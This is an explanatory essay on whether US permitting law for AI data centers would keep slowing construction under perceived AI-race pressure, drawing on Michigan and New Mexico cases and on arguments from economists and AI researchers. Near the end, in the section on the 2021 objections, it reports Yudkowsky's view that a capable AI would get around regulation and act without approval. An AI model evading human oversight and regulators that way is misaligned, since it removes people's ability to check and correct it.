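# Does permitting law hold when leaders believe they are in a decisive AI race?

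## What legal friction is and what it would mean for it to last

A data center is a building or campus that holds computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. US data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy projects 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Artificial intelligence is probably the main reason for the growth. The developer of a large AI site needs zoning approval, permits for air pollution, wetlands and wastewater, a connection to the electric grid, and sometimes the consent of a federal agency. Each approval takes time, and in most cases somebody has the power to refuse it.

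Legal friction is the delay, cost or refusal that ordinary law imposes on a building project through permits, reviews, zoning, property rights and lawsuits. A veto holder is any body that can legally stop or delay a project, such as an agency, a state, a county, a utility regulator or a court. People who want AI to develop more slowly have a reason to welcome this friction, but many in the industry see it as a handicap. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in 2025 that overlapping federal, state and local permits cause yearslong delays in the United States while China builds quickly.

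Both positions assume that the friction will still be there when it matters. That is uncertain, because the people who enforce permitting law, or could change it, may come to believe that the country is in a decisive race. The winner of such a race gains a military or economic advantage that the loser cannot undo. Race pressure is the effect of believing that a rival may gain that advantage first, whether or not the belief is true. The durability of legal friction is how much of the ordinary delay remains when race pressure is high.

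### From farmland to operation in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The developer Related Digital is building a 1.4-gigawatt data center there for Oracle and OpenAI, and the project has passed through most of the layers of American permitting.

The first source of friction was zoning, through which state and local bodies decide where most data centers may stand. Some local governments have imposed a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals. Saline's township board voted 4–1 on September 10, 2025 against rezoning the farmland. Related Digital sued two days later, and by October 15 the parties had filed a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, that let the project go ahead. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the developer agreed to pay $14 million for farmland preservation, community projects and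 fire services, and to keep noise under 55 decibels. The township was in a weak legal position because Michigan bars local governments from totally excluding a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need (Michigan Public, *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*, 2026), and Saline had no industrial land to cite in its defense. Its lawyers also warned of heavy damages. The lawsuit ended the township's refusal after 35 days, although people usually think of lawsuits as a source of delay. WXYZ reported that the court later denied a resident's request to join the case.

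The next permit covered air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a new source of emissions needs a permit before construction, usually from a state or local agency. The review is more demanding for a "major" source, which at Saline would have meant one emitting 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The site's expected emissions are about 35 tons because it will run mainly on grid power and burn diesel only as a backup. Michigan's environment department issued the permit on January 13, 2026. In October it had granted a waiver letting the developer start installing generators at its own risk, but the company told Planet Detroit (2026) that the permit came fast enough that the waiver was unnecessary.

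Three days after the air permit, the same department allowed the developer to destroy about nine acres of wetlands. In most states the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal body, would have made this decision, but Michigan and New Jersey run their own wetlands programs in certain waters. The difference matters because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. It applies to a private project only if the project needs a federal permit, federal land, or federal money. The agency then writes a full environmental impact statement or a shorter environmental assessment, unless the action belongs to a class that the agency has decided needs no detailed study, called a categorical exclusion. Opponents can sue over a study they consider inadequate. None of Saline's main approvals was federal, so NEPA did not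 apply to them.

The need for power gave another set of parties a veto. A utility or transmission company has to study whether the grid can carry a load this large, and no standard federal process governs those studies. In Michigan the local utility, DTE, also needed the state's Public Service Commission to approve its supply contracts. The commission approved them on December 18, 2025, without a contested case, the procedure in which outside parties can examine the evidence. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, appealed, and in August 2026 she asked the Court of Appeals to throw out the approval and order a full hearing, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026).

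The developer had broken ground in June without waiting for that appeal or for its wastewater permit. The state was still collecting objections to the permit in August, according to WEMU's *Saline wants answers from EGLE on proposed data center wastewater permit* (2026). The remaining work is mostly construction. The median US project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. At that pace, Saline would open around the end of 2027, though a campus of this size could well take longer. The last step is installing racks, cooling and network cables in the finished shell, for which the research group Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is complete.

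### Why many legal steps delay nothing

Saline's wastewater permit was pending for months without delaying the project, because a half-built site has no need to discharge wastewater. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project the critical path, and its length determines the finish date. The permit was not on that path, so approving it faster would not have made the project finish sooner.

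Suppose a site needs an air permit that takes 12 months and a gas turbine that takes 36. Cutting the permit time to three months would not make the site open any sooner. These proportions are realistic. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and Siemens Energy had lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). A developer who wants on-site gas power but has no place in the queue will have to wait for a turbine, however quickly the state issues the air permit.

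The critical path can also shift mid-project. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) uses regulatory filings to trace Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle will occupy in southern New Mexico. The campus was to run on two on-site gas plants. The developer asked for emission limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, each just under the 250-ton threshold. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and moved their target date from April to July.

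Oracle then switched from the turbines to fuel cells, which emit far less. Oracle (2026) presented the change as a gain for air quality and water use, while Knuhtsen and colleagues attributed it to turbines that could not clear permitting in time. Either way, the air permit was no longer the main obstacle, but the project was no closer to having power because the fuel cells needed gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico's State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, took the project off its expedited track in May and opened a full review.

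That same month another federal agency, the Bureau of Land Management, gave the pipeline fast-track permission to cross federal land, as KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reported. That permission could not bring the gas any sooner while the state's refusal and FERC's review stood. In August the pipeline company postponed the opening from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power only in 2029, but their estimate comes from a firm that sells forecasts.

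Sources disagree about how often legal steps delay the industry as a whole. A report from the data firm Sightline Climate found that as many as half of the projects due in 2026 could be delayed, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) listed power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition among the causes. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such counts include campuses that existed only as announcements. Their forecast for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves changed by about 1% in six months. They conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but can delay it by months. Their objection to the counting method seems right, whatever the true numbers are, because a county that rejects a project with no customer, no power and no equipment on order has not delayed any computing.

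### The tools for removing friction

A government that wants to build faster has several instruments, and each reaches only some of the veto holders.

| Tool | Veto holders it reaches | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of Congress reaches federal agencies and can narrow lawsuits; a state law reaches state agencies and local governments | Constitutional limits, such as the duty to pay for land |
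| Executive order | Federal agencies, within the discretion that statutes give them | States, counties, state utility regulators, courts |
| Emergency declaration | The bodies covered by whichever emergency statutes it activates | Every rule those statutes do not touch |
| Federal land | Private landowners and, for the most part, local zoning boards | NEPA, state air and water permits, grid connection |
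| Compulsory purchase | Owners who refuse to sell | Permits for whatever goes up on the land |
| Preemption | Lower levels of government | The rules of the higher level |

Executive orders are the quickest to issue, but one would have achieved almost nothing at Saline, because the president commands none of the bodies that could say no there: a township board, a state environment department, a state utility commission and the state's courts. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump issued in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centers, is addressed to federal agencies, and the law firm Williams Mullen's *Beat the AI Clock* (2026) leaves open how far state and local policies will constrain it. Even inside the federal government, an order works through existing statutes. To create a categorical exclusion, for example, an agency normally has to show that projects of that type have no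 significant environmental effects. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts in Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025) that anyone can show this for data centers, given their large footprints, and he expects lawsuits over the exceptions.

A developer who leases federal land largely escapes the county's zoning vote, but the lease is itself a federal decision and so is subject to NEPA, which a private site like Saline can avoid altogether. Compulsory purchase is for land whose owners won't sell. By filing a declaration of taking in court, the US government gets title at once and settles the price later. At Saline the landowners were suing alongside the developer, so there was no reluctant seller.

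Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. It reaches furthest into the layers where most data center decisions are made, and it usually takes an act of a legislature. For example, a recent West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Federal agencies are less free to preempt. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. It could have written a national rule instead, but that would almost inevitably have drawn legal challenges over its jurisdiction, according to Latitude Media.

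Some government powers affect the supply of equipment without changing permit requirements. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give certain contracts priority over others. A president could in principle use it to move a data center up the queue for turbines, which at some sites would save more time than waiving every permit.

### War, declared emergency and believed race

Leaders use these tools under different conditions, and the conditions change what the law allows. In a war, statutes written for wartime take effect, and legislators and judges tend to defer more to the executive. A declared emergency is a formal act, with a date and a text, that activates specific powers a legislature has already written into law. A court can check whether an official stayed within those powers.

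No statute takes effect just because a president, a governor or a county commissioner becomes convinced that China may win the AI race. That belief can affect permitting only through the choices of people with ordinary powers, such as a legislator who votes for preemption, a regulator who skips a hearing or a judge who declines to halt construction. Evidence from wartime may therefore overstate what a race alone would do.

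It is also hard to tell whether leaders believe they are in a decisive race. FERC justified its June orders partly by the goal of "leading the global race on artificial intelligence," and West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China. But officials who wanted data centers for the tax revenue would have had reason to give the same justifications.

### Four things that can happen to a rule

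Under race pressure, a piece of legal friction can hold, be shortened, be bypassed or be abolished. It holds if the same body decides by the same rules in about the same time and can still refuse, as New Mexico's land commissioner did. It is shortened if the body decides faster but keeps the power to refuse, as in the Bureau of Land Management's fast-track review. It is bypassed if one project avoids the rule while it stays in force for everyone else, for instance by moving onto federal land to escape a zoning board. It is abolished if a government removes the rule, or the veto, for a whole class of projects, as West Virginia did with its counties.

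The friction is easier to restore in some categories than in others. An agency that has shortened its reviews can lengthen them again when the pressure passes, whereas a county that has lost its veto needs the legislature to restore it.

Speed alone doesn't establish any of this. Saline's zoning refusal collapsed in five weeks, but under a general rule of Michigan land law that applies to gravel pits as much as to AI. Attributing a quick approval to race pressure requires knowing how long the same step takes without that pressure.

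### Average delay and race-case delay

An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that legal steps add 12 months to a large data center in ordinary times, and only 2 months when leaders believe that they are in a decisive race. Suppose also that the chance of their coming to believe this is 30%. The average delay is then

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 8.4 + 0.6 = 9 months.

Permitting law delays AI by 12 months under ordinary conditions and by 2 months when leaders believe they are in a decisive race. Its durability, the share of the ordinary delay that remains in a race, is therefore one sixth. The average delay of 9 months could lead a reader to conclude that permitting law slows AI substantially, but the delay is not 9 months in either case.

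For anyone who counts on friction to slow AI, the 2 months of delay in the race case is the more important figure. They presumably want extra time most when developers and governments are hurrying, since testing and oversight are then most likely to suffer. If delay were useful only in the race case, friction would provide an expected 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 useful months, and the other 8.4 months in the average would have no value. Someone who fears losing the race more than running it carelessly needs to know the same figure, but will be glad that it is low.

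Even the 2 can be too high, because the example assumes that all the legal months lie on the critical path. Suppose the legal steps run alongside an eight-month wait for a turbine. In ordinary times, the law adds 12 − 8 = 4 months. In the race case, the permits are finished long before the turbine arrives, so the law adds nothing.

Even complete permit records from calm years can establish only the 12, so evidence about the 2 has to come from times when leaders thought a rival might get there first.

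## The view that race pressure removes legal friction

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced how people at the leading AI companies picture the future, expects building restrictions to matter little once the stakes of AI are high enough. He argued this in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match skilled people at almost any mental work. Shulman assumes that AGI exists, that robots do the physical work, and that the resulting economy could double in size within months.

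The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that growth on this scale might require thousands of new nuclear plants every couple of months, when the world now struggles to build about a dozen a year. Rich countries restrict construction heavily. Shulman agreed that these restrictions are costly, noting that legal limits in New York and San Francisco push housing prices to several times construction costs. But he thought they were a poor guide to what would happen with AI.

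### One permissive place is enough

Shulman's answer starts with the size of the gains. A new apartment block adds a little to a city's revenue, so the city loses little by refusing it. In his scenario, a government that lets AI-run industry build could multiply its people's incomes a hundredfold, and he expects some governments to make a great effort to get those gains.

Countries would not all have to agree, because a regulatory haven, a place that permits what others restrict, could attract the activity. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering investors a favorable environment. If the United States blocked construction, the UAE could allow it, and the new industry could then spread to trading partners and eventually to the oceans and space. He thinks seeing this would encourage more restrictive countries to change their rules.

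Fear adds to the pressure, because a country that held back would see its rival's economy, and then its rival's armed forces, outgrow its own. Shulman considers this military pressure the most powerful.

He also expects AI to make the procedures easier, because "unlimited cheap lawyers" could handle the paperwork and AI advisers could help officials and voters adjust. This seems to be his weakest reason, because opponents would have the same lawyers. A resident who could never have paid for a challenge to an environmental study could have an AI draft one. AI drafting would presumably also multiply the public comments that regulators receive, which already ran to thousands for Project Jupiter. Better paperwork also does not help a developer whose township has simply decided to refuse.

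Most of this argument concerns the world as a whole. If Abu Dhabi builds what Michigan refuses, AI advances roughly on schedule and Michigan's zoning law does not change. Only pressure from rivals affects the law of the country that is holding back, so whether American permitting law holds depends mainly on how strong that pressure is and whom it reaches.

### Civilian nuclear power and the bomb

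Skeptics often cite nuclear power as a technology that regulation held back despite its benefits. Shulman agrees that safety requirements made nuclear power uncompetitive in most places, even though it is much safer than fossil fuels and could be fairly cheap. He also notes that Germany and Japan turned against it even after building plants.

Shulman thinks the nuclear power precedent fails because the countries that gave up nuclear power lost so little. France gets a large share of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it could not supply the whole world, and its power was never ten times cheaper than the alternatives. A few permissive countries could therefore gain only a small part of the technology's benefits. No country lost the Cold War because it had built too few civilian reactors, but the major powers either developed nuclear weapons or relied on allies that had. Shulman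 expects AI to create some of the same military pressure as nuclear weapons and to have a far greater economic effect than reactors could have had.

The comparison explains why a government would want to build, but it is less informative about permits. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret during a war, whereas private companies are building AI data centers in peacetime, near residents who can vote.

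Shulman allows one large exception, an agreement among the great powers. Even people who favor fast growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month, so that politics could keep up. But anyone who argues for slowing down on safety grounds will be told that a rival going at full speed is even more frightening. If the great powers could agree to limit that fear, he told 80,000 Hours, "you could see a significant slowdown." He said he would happily debate whether the chance of this was 10% or 90%. He thinks, however, that people who predict such restraint based on local opposition to housing have to "meet a higher burden," because a single jurisdiction can block a reactor, while holding back AI would take all the great powers.

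### What "unlikely" covers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a similar conclusion but concede more to the other side. They ask whether AI could raise world output growth above 30% a year, and they treat regulation as one of the more serious reasons it might not. They think this objection has become more plausible because modern AI depends on enormous amounts of computation, which requires large buildings that regulators can find.

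They weigh this against the military value of AI, the size of the economic gains, and the falling cost of training. They cite two estimates for computer vision, in which better software halved the computation needed for a given result every 16 months or every 9 months. At those rates, a developer that could not add computers for three years could by the end still do about 5 or 16 times as much work with the ones it had. A limit on sites would thus lose much of its absolute effect. In a race, though, rivals would have the better software too, so the developer with more computers would still be ahead, and developers would still have a reason to fight the limit.

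Their baseline for AI regulation is nuclear arms control, in which governments coordinate but have not stopped proliferation. They also cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and England repealed the bans once they looked futile.

This case bears only indirectly on permitting. England tried to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, so the closest modern parallel is export controls on chips. A developer also can't hide a gigawatt campus from a county zoning board the way a smuggler can hide a blueprint. The case is better evidence for the haven argument, since a valuable technology reached places willing to use it. It also shows that a law can remain in force for decades after it stops working.

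Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. To block it, restrictions would have to hold for several decades, probably worldwide. They accept that regulation may delay the economic impact of AI. A permitting delay of two or three years would therefore be consistent with their conclusion, and it could matter a great deal to someone who wants time for testing and oversight.

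### How talk of a race becomes deregulation

Unlike Shulman and the two economists, who predict what governments will do, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended a policy to the American government. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he called the barriers to building data centers in the United States "entirely self-made." He named permitting, utility regulation, federal rules for transmission lines and NEPA reviews, which he said stretch projects of a few years to a decade or more. He also blamed climate commitments, including those of the technology companies, and wanted "a broad deregulatory agenda" at the very least.

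Aschenbrenner supported this with a calculation about natural gas. A computing cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, would need about 1,200 new wells. Forty drilling rigs, each completing three wells a month, could drill them in ten months. He recognized that generators would be harder to get than gas, but thought enough power plants would cost about $100 billion. The turbine backlogs of 2026 suggest that he underestimated how hard it would be to get generators.

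His essay is better evidence of what a person convinced there is a race will demand than of what governments will grant. He feared that American rules would drive the data centers to the Middle East, which assumes that the rules were still an obstacle.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how such demands turn into policy in the United States. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any risk reduction that oversight could achieve. A government that accepts this will put off regulation until it has won. US officials describe AI as a contest with China that only one side can win. Companies then use the same language when they ask for relief, as OpenAI did when it warned that state AI laws could undermine national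 security. How much oversight to require is an ordinary policy question with several reasonable answers, but it is then treated as a question of survival, and lenience looks patriotic. When one country loosens its rules, its rival also becomes more reluctant to accept limits.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first brings more security than rushing takes away. He disputes all three premises. On a popular public ranking, for example, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. His objections may be good reasons not to race, but they do little to show that governments won't, because race pressure depends on what leaders believe.

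His own material includes a case in which race pressure failed to change the law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law. The loosening he describes in China was also limited. The government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the security assessments and content controls.

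Abiri writes mainly about safety rules for AI systems, but the race argument is more persuasive against building permits, because a developer can easily show that a permit delayed a project by eight months. The delay from a safety test is harder to separate from ordinary engineering. But few people would notice the repeal of a testing requirement, while the neighbors of a planned data center know exactly what they would lose if the zoning hearing were eliminated.

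Companies have also applied the argument to construction. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission in which Anthropic urged the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers" to rapid AI deployment and warned that a lack of energy might force American developers overseas. Later that year, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) called building AI in the United States a national security imperative and estimated that the sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028.

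### The people who gain and the people who can refuse

The benefits of speed go largely to developers, their customers and perhaps the national government, but a township or a state agency often holds the veto. The argument so far leaves out this division because it treats a country as a single decision-maker.

Developers could in principle share their gains with communities. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center and finds that a one-year delay would cost an American owner about $543 million, more than 5% of the site's value over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. The campus at Saline is 14 times as large, so if the loss grew in proportion, a year's delay there would cost about $7.6 billion. The developer promised $14 million in its settlement with the township, less than 0.2% of that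 amount. The scaling is crude, but it suggests that developers could offer communities far more than they do.

But money has not reliably secured consent. In Loudoun County, Virginia, tax revenue from data centers saves the average homeowner an estimated $3,000 a year, according to the advocacy group Independent Women (2026). Residents already receive this benefit, unlike the incomes in Shulman's scenario. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Virginia legislators have proposed bills to block new development. In a July 2026 poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, with Republicans, Democrats and independents in agreement. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), which favors building, concedes that residents have fair questions about noise, water and electricity bills, and that secrecy around some projects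 has made them more distrustful.

Some local officials respond to the national security argument. In spring 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data center on 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests. The Regulatory Review reported that officials cited both economic and national security benefits. Since the economic benefits alone might have persuaded them, the vote is only weak evidence of race pressure.

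### Whether the gains will be believed in time

Shulman expects restrictive governments to change course partly because they will see permissive ones getting rich. But the data centers that would produce this wealth need approval first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months to begin operating after it has its major permits and a plan for power. A county that votes today therefore has to rely on a forecast, because the computing power it is deciding about will not arrive for two years or more.

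If the forecast persuades only people in Washington, it will affect county decisions slowly or not at all. In September 2026, Christian Britschgi, who covers zoning for the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that national security concerns about winning the AI race still gave data centers some support among federal policymakers, while states and localities were "joining in one crackdown." President Trump had just called data centers the "Golden Goose" and warned that communities without them would end up "backwards and poor."

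Britschgi also observed that a year earlier most of the public had no interest in data centers, and those with an opinion were evenly split. By September 2026, repeated surveys found large majorities against having one nearby. AI became much more capable over the same year, so greater awareness of its abilities has not softened local resistance so far. The promise of AI may even add to that resistance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list the fear that AI will automate large amounts of human labor as one cause of the backlash. In Shulman's scenario, the enormous incomes come from that automation, so a voter could believe his forecast and still vote against the data center.

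None of this refutes Shulman, whose scenario is much more extreme than the present. If incomes in a neighboring country rose tenfold, public opinion might change quickly. But his argument is strongest for a stage of AI development when the decisive sites may already be running, and weaker for the years when developers are still looking for land.

### Havens inside the United States

The haven argument has a domestic version. A proponent quoted in National Review's *The Free-Market Case for Data Centers* says that the more often one state refuses data centers, the more opportunities open up in states that accept them. The distribution of American data centers fits this claim fairly well. Four fifths of them were in 15 states, according to the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), and Independent Women counts at least 37 states with tax incentives to attract them.

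Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's speed to "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which developers avoid obstacles by choosing friendly states, and often sites far from large cities. OpenAI had power at the first phase of its campus in Abilene, Texas, within 13 months. They also assume a state like Texas rather than Massachusetts in their 24-month estimate for the whole country. On this account, which doesn't require anyone to believe in a race, developers have mostly bypassed legal friction, and the strict states have kept their rules but lost the projects.

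Bypassing works only while enough states stay open to data centers, which became less certain in 2026. In June San Marcos became the first city in Texas to ban data centers through its zoning code. A state senator promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*), as one would expect in a state that welcomes data centers. But in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit, Truth on the Market reported. Legislators in Georgia and Oklahoma, also known for light regulation, have proposed bills against new development.

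The Texas freeze may be short, and the bill is not yet law. Still, these events count against the simplest form of the argument, which holds that each refusal elsewhere makes welcoming states more eager to host projects. When one state turns projects away, they add to the load on another state's grid, and residents there may object too. The proponent in National Review acknowledges that uncertainty about policy raises the cost of building everywhere, and that the growth may go to other countries.

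In *Compute in America*, Arnab Datta proposes "special compute zones," where the federal government would speed up energy permits for companies that meet security standards for AI. He blames the risk of lawsuits for much of the delay in permitting and points to the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, whose approval took a decade. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the proposal, justifies it by pointing to the race. It warns that Middle Eastern countries are courting AI companies and that China has begun its own building program. A developer in such a zone would avoid much of the usual legal friction but would have to meet the security standards, which bear more directly on AI safety than a wetlands permit does.

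### Havens abroad

Permissive law alone doesn't decide where companies build, or more of the world's computing power would be in the Persian Gulf. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of advanced AI computing capacity in 2025, China had 14% and the European Union had less than 5%. They estimate that once a large project has its major permits, it takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These times mainly reflect grid connections, equipment and construction. They show that companies have a strong reason to build where they can get power quickly, but they don't measure how much of Germany's disadvantage comes from permitting law.

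In the model, a lead could also disappear easily. The UAE ranks first of ten countries, but a data center there is worth only about 3.5% more than one in the United States. An extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Three of those four are democracies with their own permitting systems, so a country can compete for data centers while keeping legal constraints on building them.

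The Gulf has limits that Shulman's example leaves out. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The ranking excludes the war, and in the model a prolonged conflict would drop the UAE to sixth place. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. They also need foreign chips, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones.

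Chips limit China as well. Its government can override local opposition and speed up permits, but the country's AI chip production in 2025 was probably only 1% to 4% of the American level. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China already has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. Faster permitting therefore adds little to Chinese computing power for now, though American officials may fear otherwise.

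Many of the people who feel the most pressure from the race don't want to avoid domestic restrictions by building abroad. Situational Awareness compares putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there, and warns against leaving such sites to "brutal, capricious autocrats." A government that agrees cannot send its most important projects to Abu Dhabi when a county refuses them, so it has more reason to try to remove the restrictions at home.

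## The view that legal friction survives race pressure

Shulman's argument depends on somebody with power over permits wanting the gains from AI enough to remove legal obstacles. Opponents can accept that the gains are large and that leaders fear a rival. They argue that the power to refuse a data center belongs mostly to people who would gain little from AI and worry little about a rival, and that nobody can easily take this power away from them.

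### The objections of 2021

Erdil and Besiroglu trace the idea that regulation could hold back AI-driven growth to Ben Jones, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Garfinkel, who all raised it in 2021. Jones and Garfinkel were reviewing Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, and found this plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Garfinkel only for the general possibility that regulation would limit such growth.

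Jones, an economist, thought 30% growth very unlikely. At that rate, incomes would double about every two and a half years, making much existing equipment and skill worthless. Airplane owners and pilots would try to block whatever replaced air travel. Doctors, lawyers and unionized government workers would resist too. Jones added that most of the world's people live in countries that have not adopted the technology already available, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the leading economies, and in some cases 100 times lower.

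That last observation counts against Shulman's expectation that the prospect of a hundredfold rise in incomes will overcome resistance. Some countries could already gain that much from existing technology and have not done so. But the obstacles Jones lists for them are corruption, civil conflict and weak property rights, which a government can't remove by changing a permitting rule. Jones's comparison is therefore weaker evidence about a rich country whose legislature could quickly repeal such a rule.

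Politics was also only Jones's secondary argument. His main one was that growth depends on whatever AI does badly, which he thought was enough on its own to limit a surge. He did not discuss races between countries. Davidson replied that political resistance could cause significant delay, but doubted it could prevent explosive growth permanently. He argued that a single region that let AI automate its economy would either persuade the others to follow or outgrow them. Shulman made the same haven argument three years later.

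Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was more pessimistic about regulators. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he pointed out that rich countries could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and building houses. They forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. He also said researchers could design a vaccine in a day but wait years for permission to sell it.

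Christiano replied that AI could still improve the production of factories, solar panels, power lines and "the 100 other things that go in datacenters". He said some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but the whole world probably would not. Yudkowsky answered that regulators everywhere "make the same mistakes with an almost perfect precision".

They disagreed about whether refusals are independent. A developer who keeps asking will eventually find a jurisdiction that agrees if each one decides for its own reasons, but asking more jurisdictions helps much less if they copy one another or share dislikes. The resistance in Texas, Georgia and Oklahoma in 2026 fits Yudkowsky's account better than those states' reputations would have suggested.

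Yudkowsky did acknowledge that some industries grow before regulators can stop them. His example was Bitcoin, which reached a trillion dollars in value and consumed huge amounts of electricity and computing hardware. AI has since followed a similar path. Chatbots and coding tools needed almost no permits, and investors who expect profits from them now pay for data centers, which need many permits.

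He also did not expect friction to make anyone safer. In his account, bureaucracy slows the economy much more than it slows AI research, and it lasts only until some AI is capable enough to get around it. That AI would then act "without FDA approval", a reference to the US medicines regulator. This version of the argument gives little support to the hope that permits will allow more time for safety work.

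Erdil and Besiroglu reject the objection that regulation will block explosive growth, but they call that outcome only "unlikely", which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%. They also leave open how a technology's value affects how strongly it is regulated. They say the historical record is sparse because few technologies, if any, have been able to raise output tenfold.

### AI as a normal technology

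*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent argument that institutions will determine how fast AI changes society. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes the stages of AI progress, from inventing a method, through products and early adoption, to organizations adapting to it, and finds "speed limits at every stage". Factory owners had to reorganize their businesses to benefit from electricity, and some uses of AI will require new laws and norms. He argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

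In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis and argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. They conclude that institutions can intervene at many points and can worry less about how fast capabilities grow, even if AI begins to improve itself. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, took the essay to mean that society can control AI "through normal order". Narayanan and Kapoor were also skeptical that an arms race was forcing governments to abandon regulation. They thought it unclear whether rhetoric about competition between the United States and China had slowed AI regulation in either country.

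However, most of the slowness Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from habits and business models rather than law. No president can waive those, so that slowness may well survive a race, but this doesn't tell us whether a zoning rule would. The legal limits they describe also apply mainly to the use of AI. A hospital could keep refusing to let AI treat patients while the company that trained the model got its next data center approved in weeks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarizes their essay as giving AI methods, applications and adoption different timescales. Data center permits probably most directly affect the pace of new methods, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor least.

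### Why a local veto is hard to move

A better argument that legal friction will last is that American law divides the power to refuse a project among different bodies. None of the bodies that could refuse the Saline campus takes orders from the president, so a president who believes in an AI race has to persuade them or find someone who can overrule them.

Persuading the neighbors is difficult because they bear most of the harm, such as noise and lost farmland, while the whole country would share the benefits of winning. Suppose a campus adds $10 billion to the expected value of winning, an invented figure, and 340 million Americans share it equally. Each gets about $29, and Saline's 2,277 residents together get about $67,000. They would get the same $29 each if the campus went to another county. So a resident can believe the race is real, want America to win, and still have good reason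 to oppose the site.

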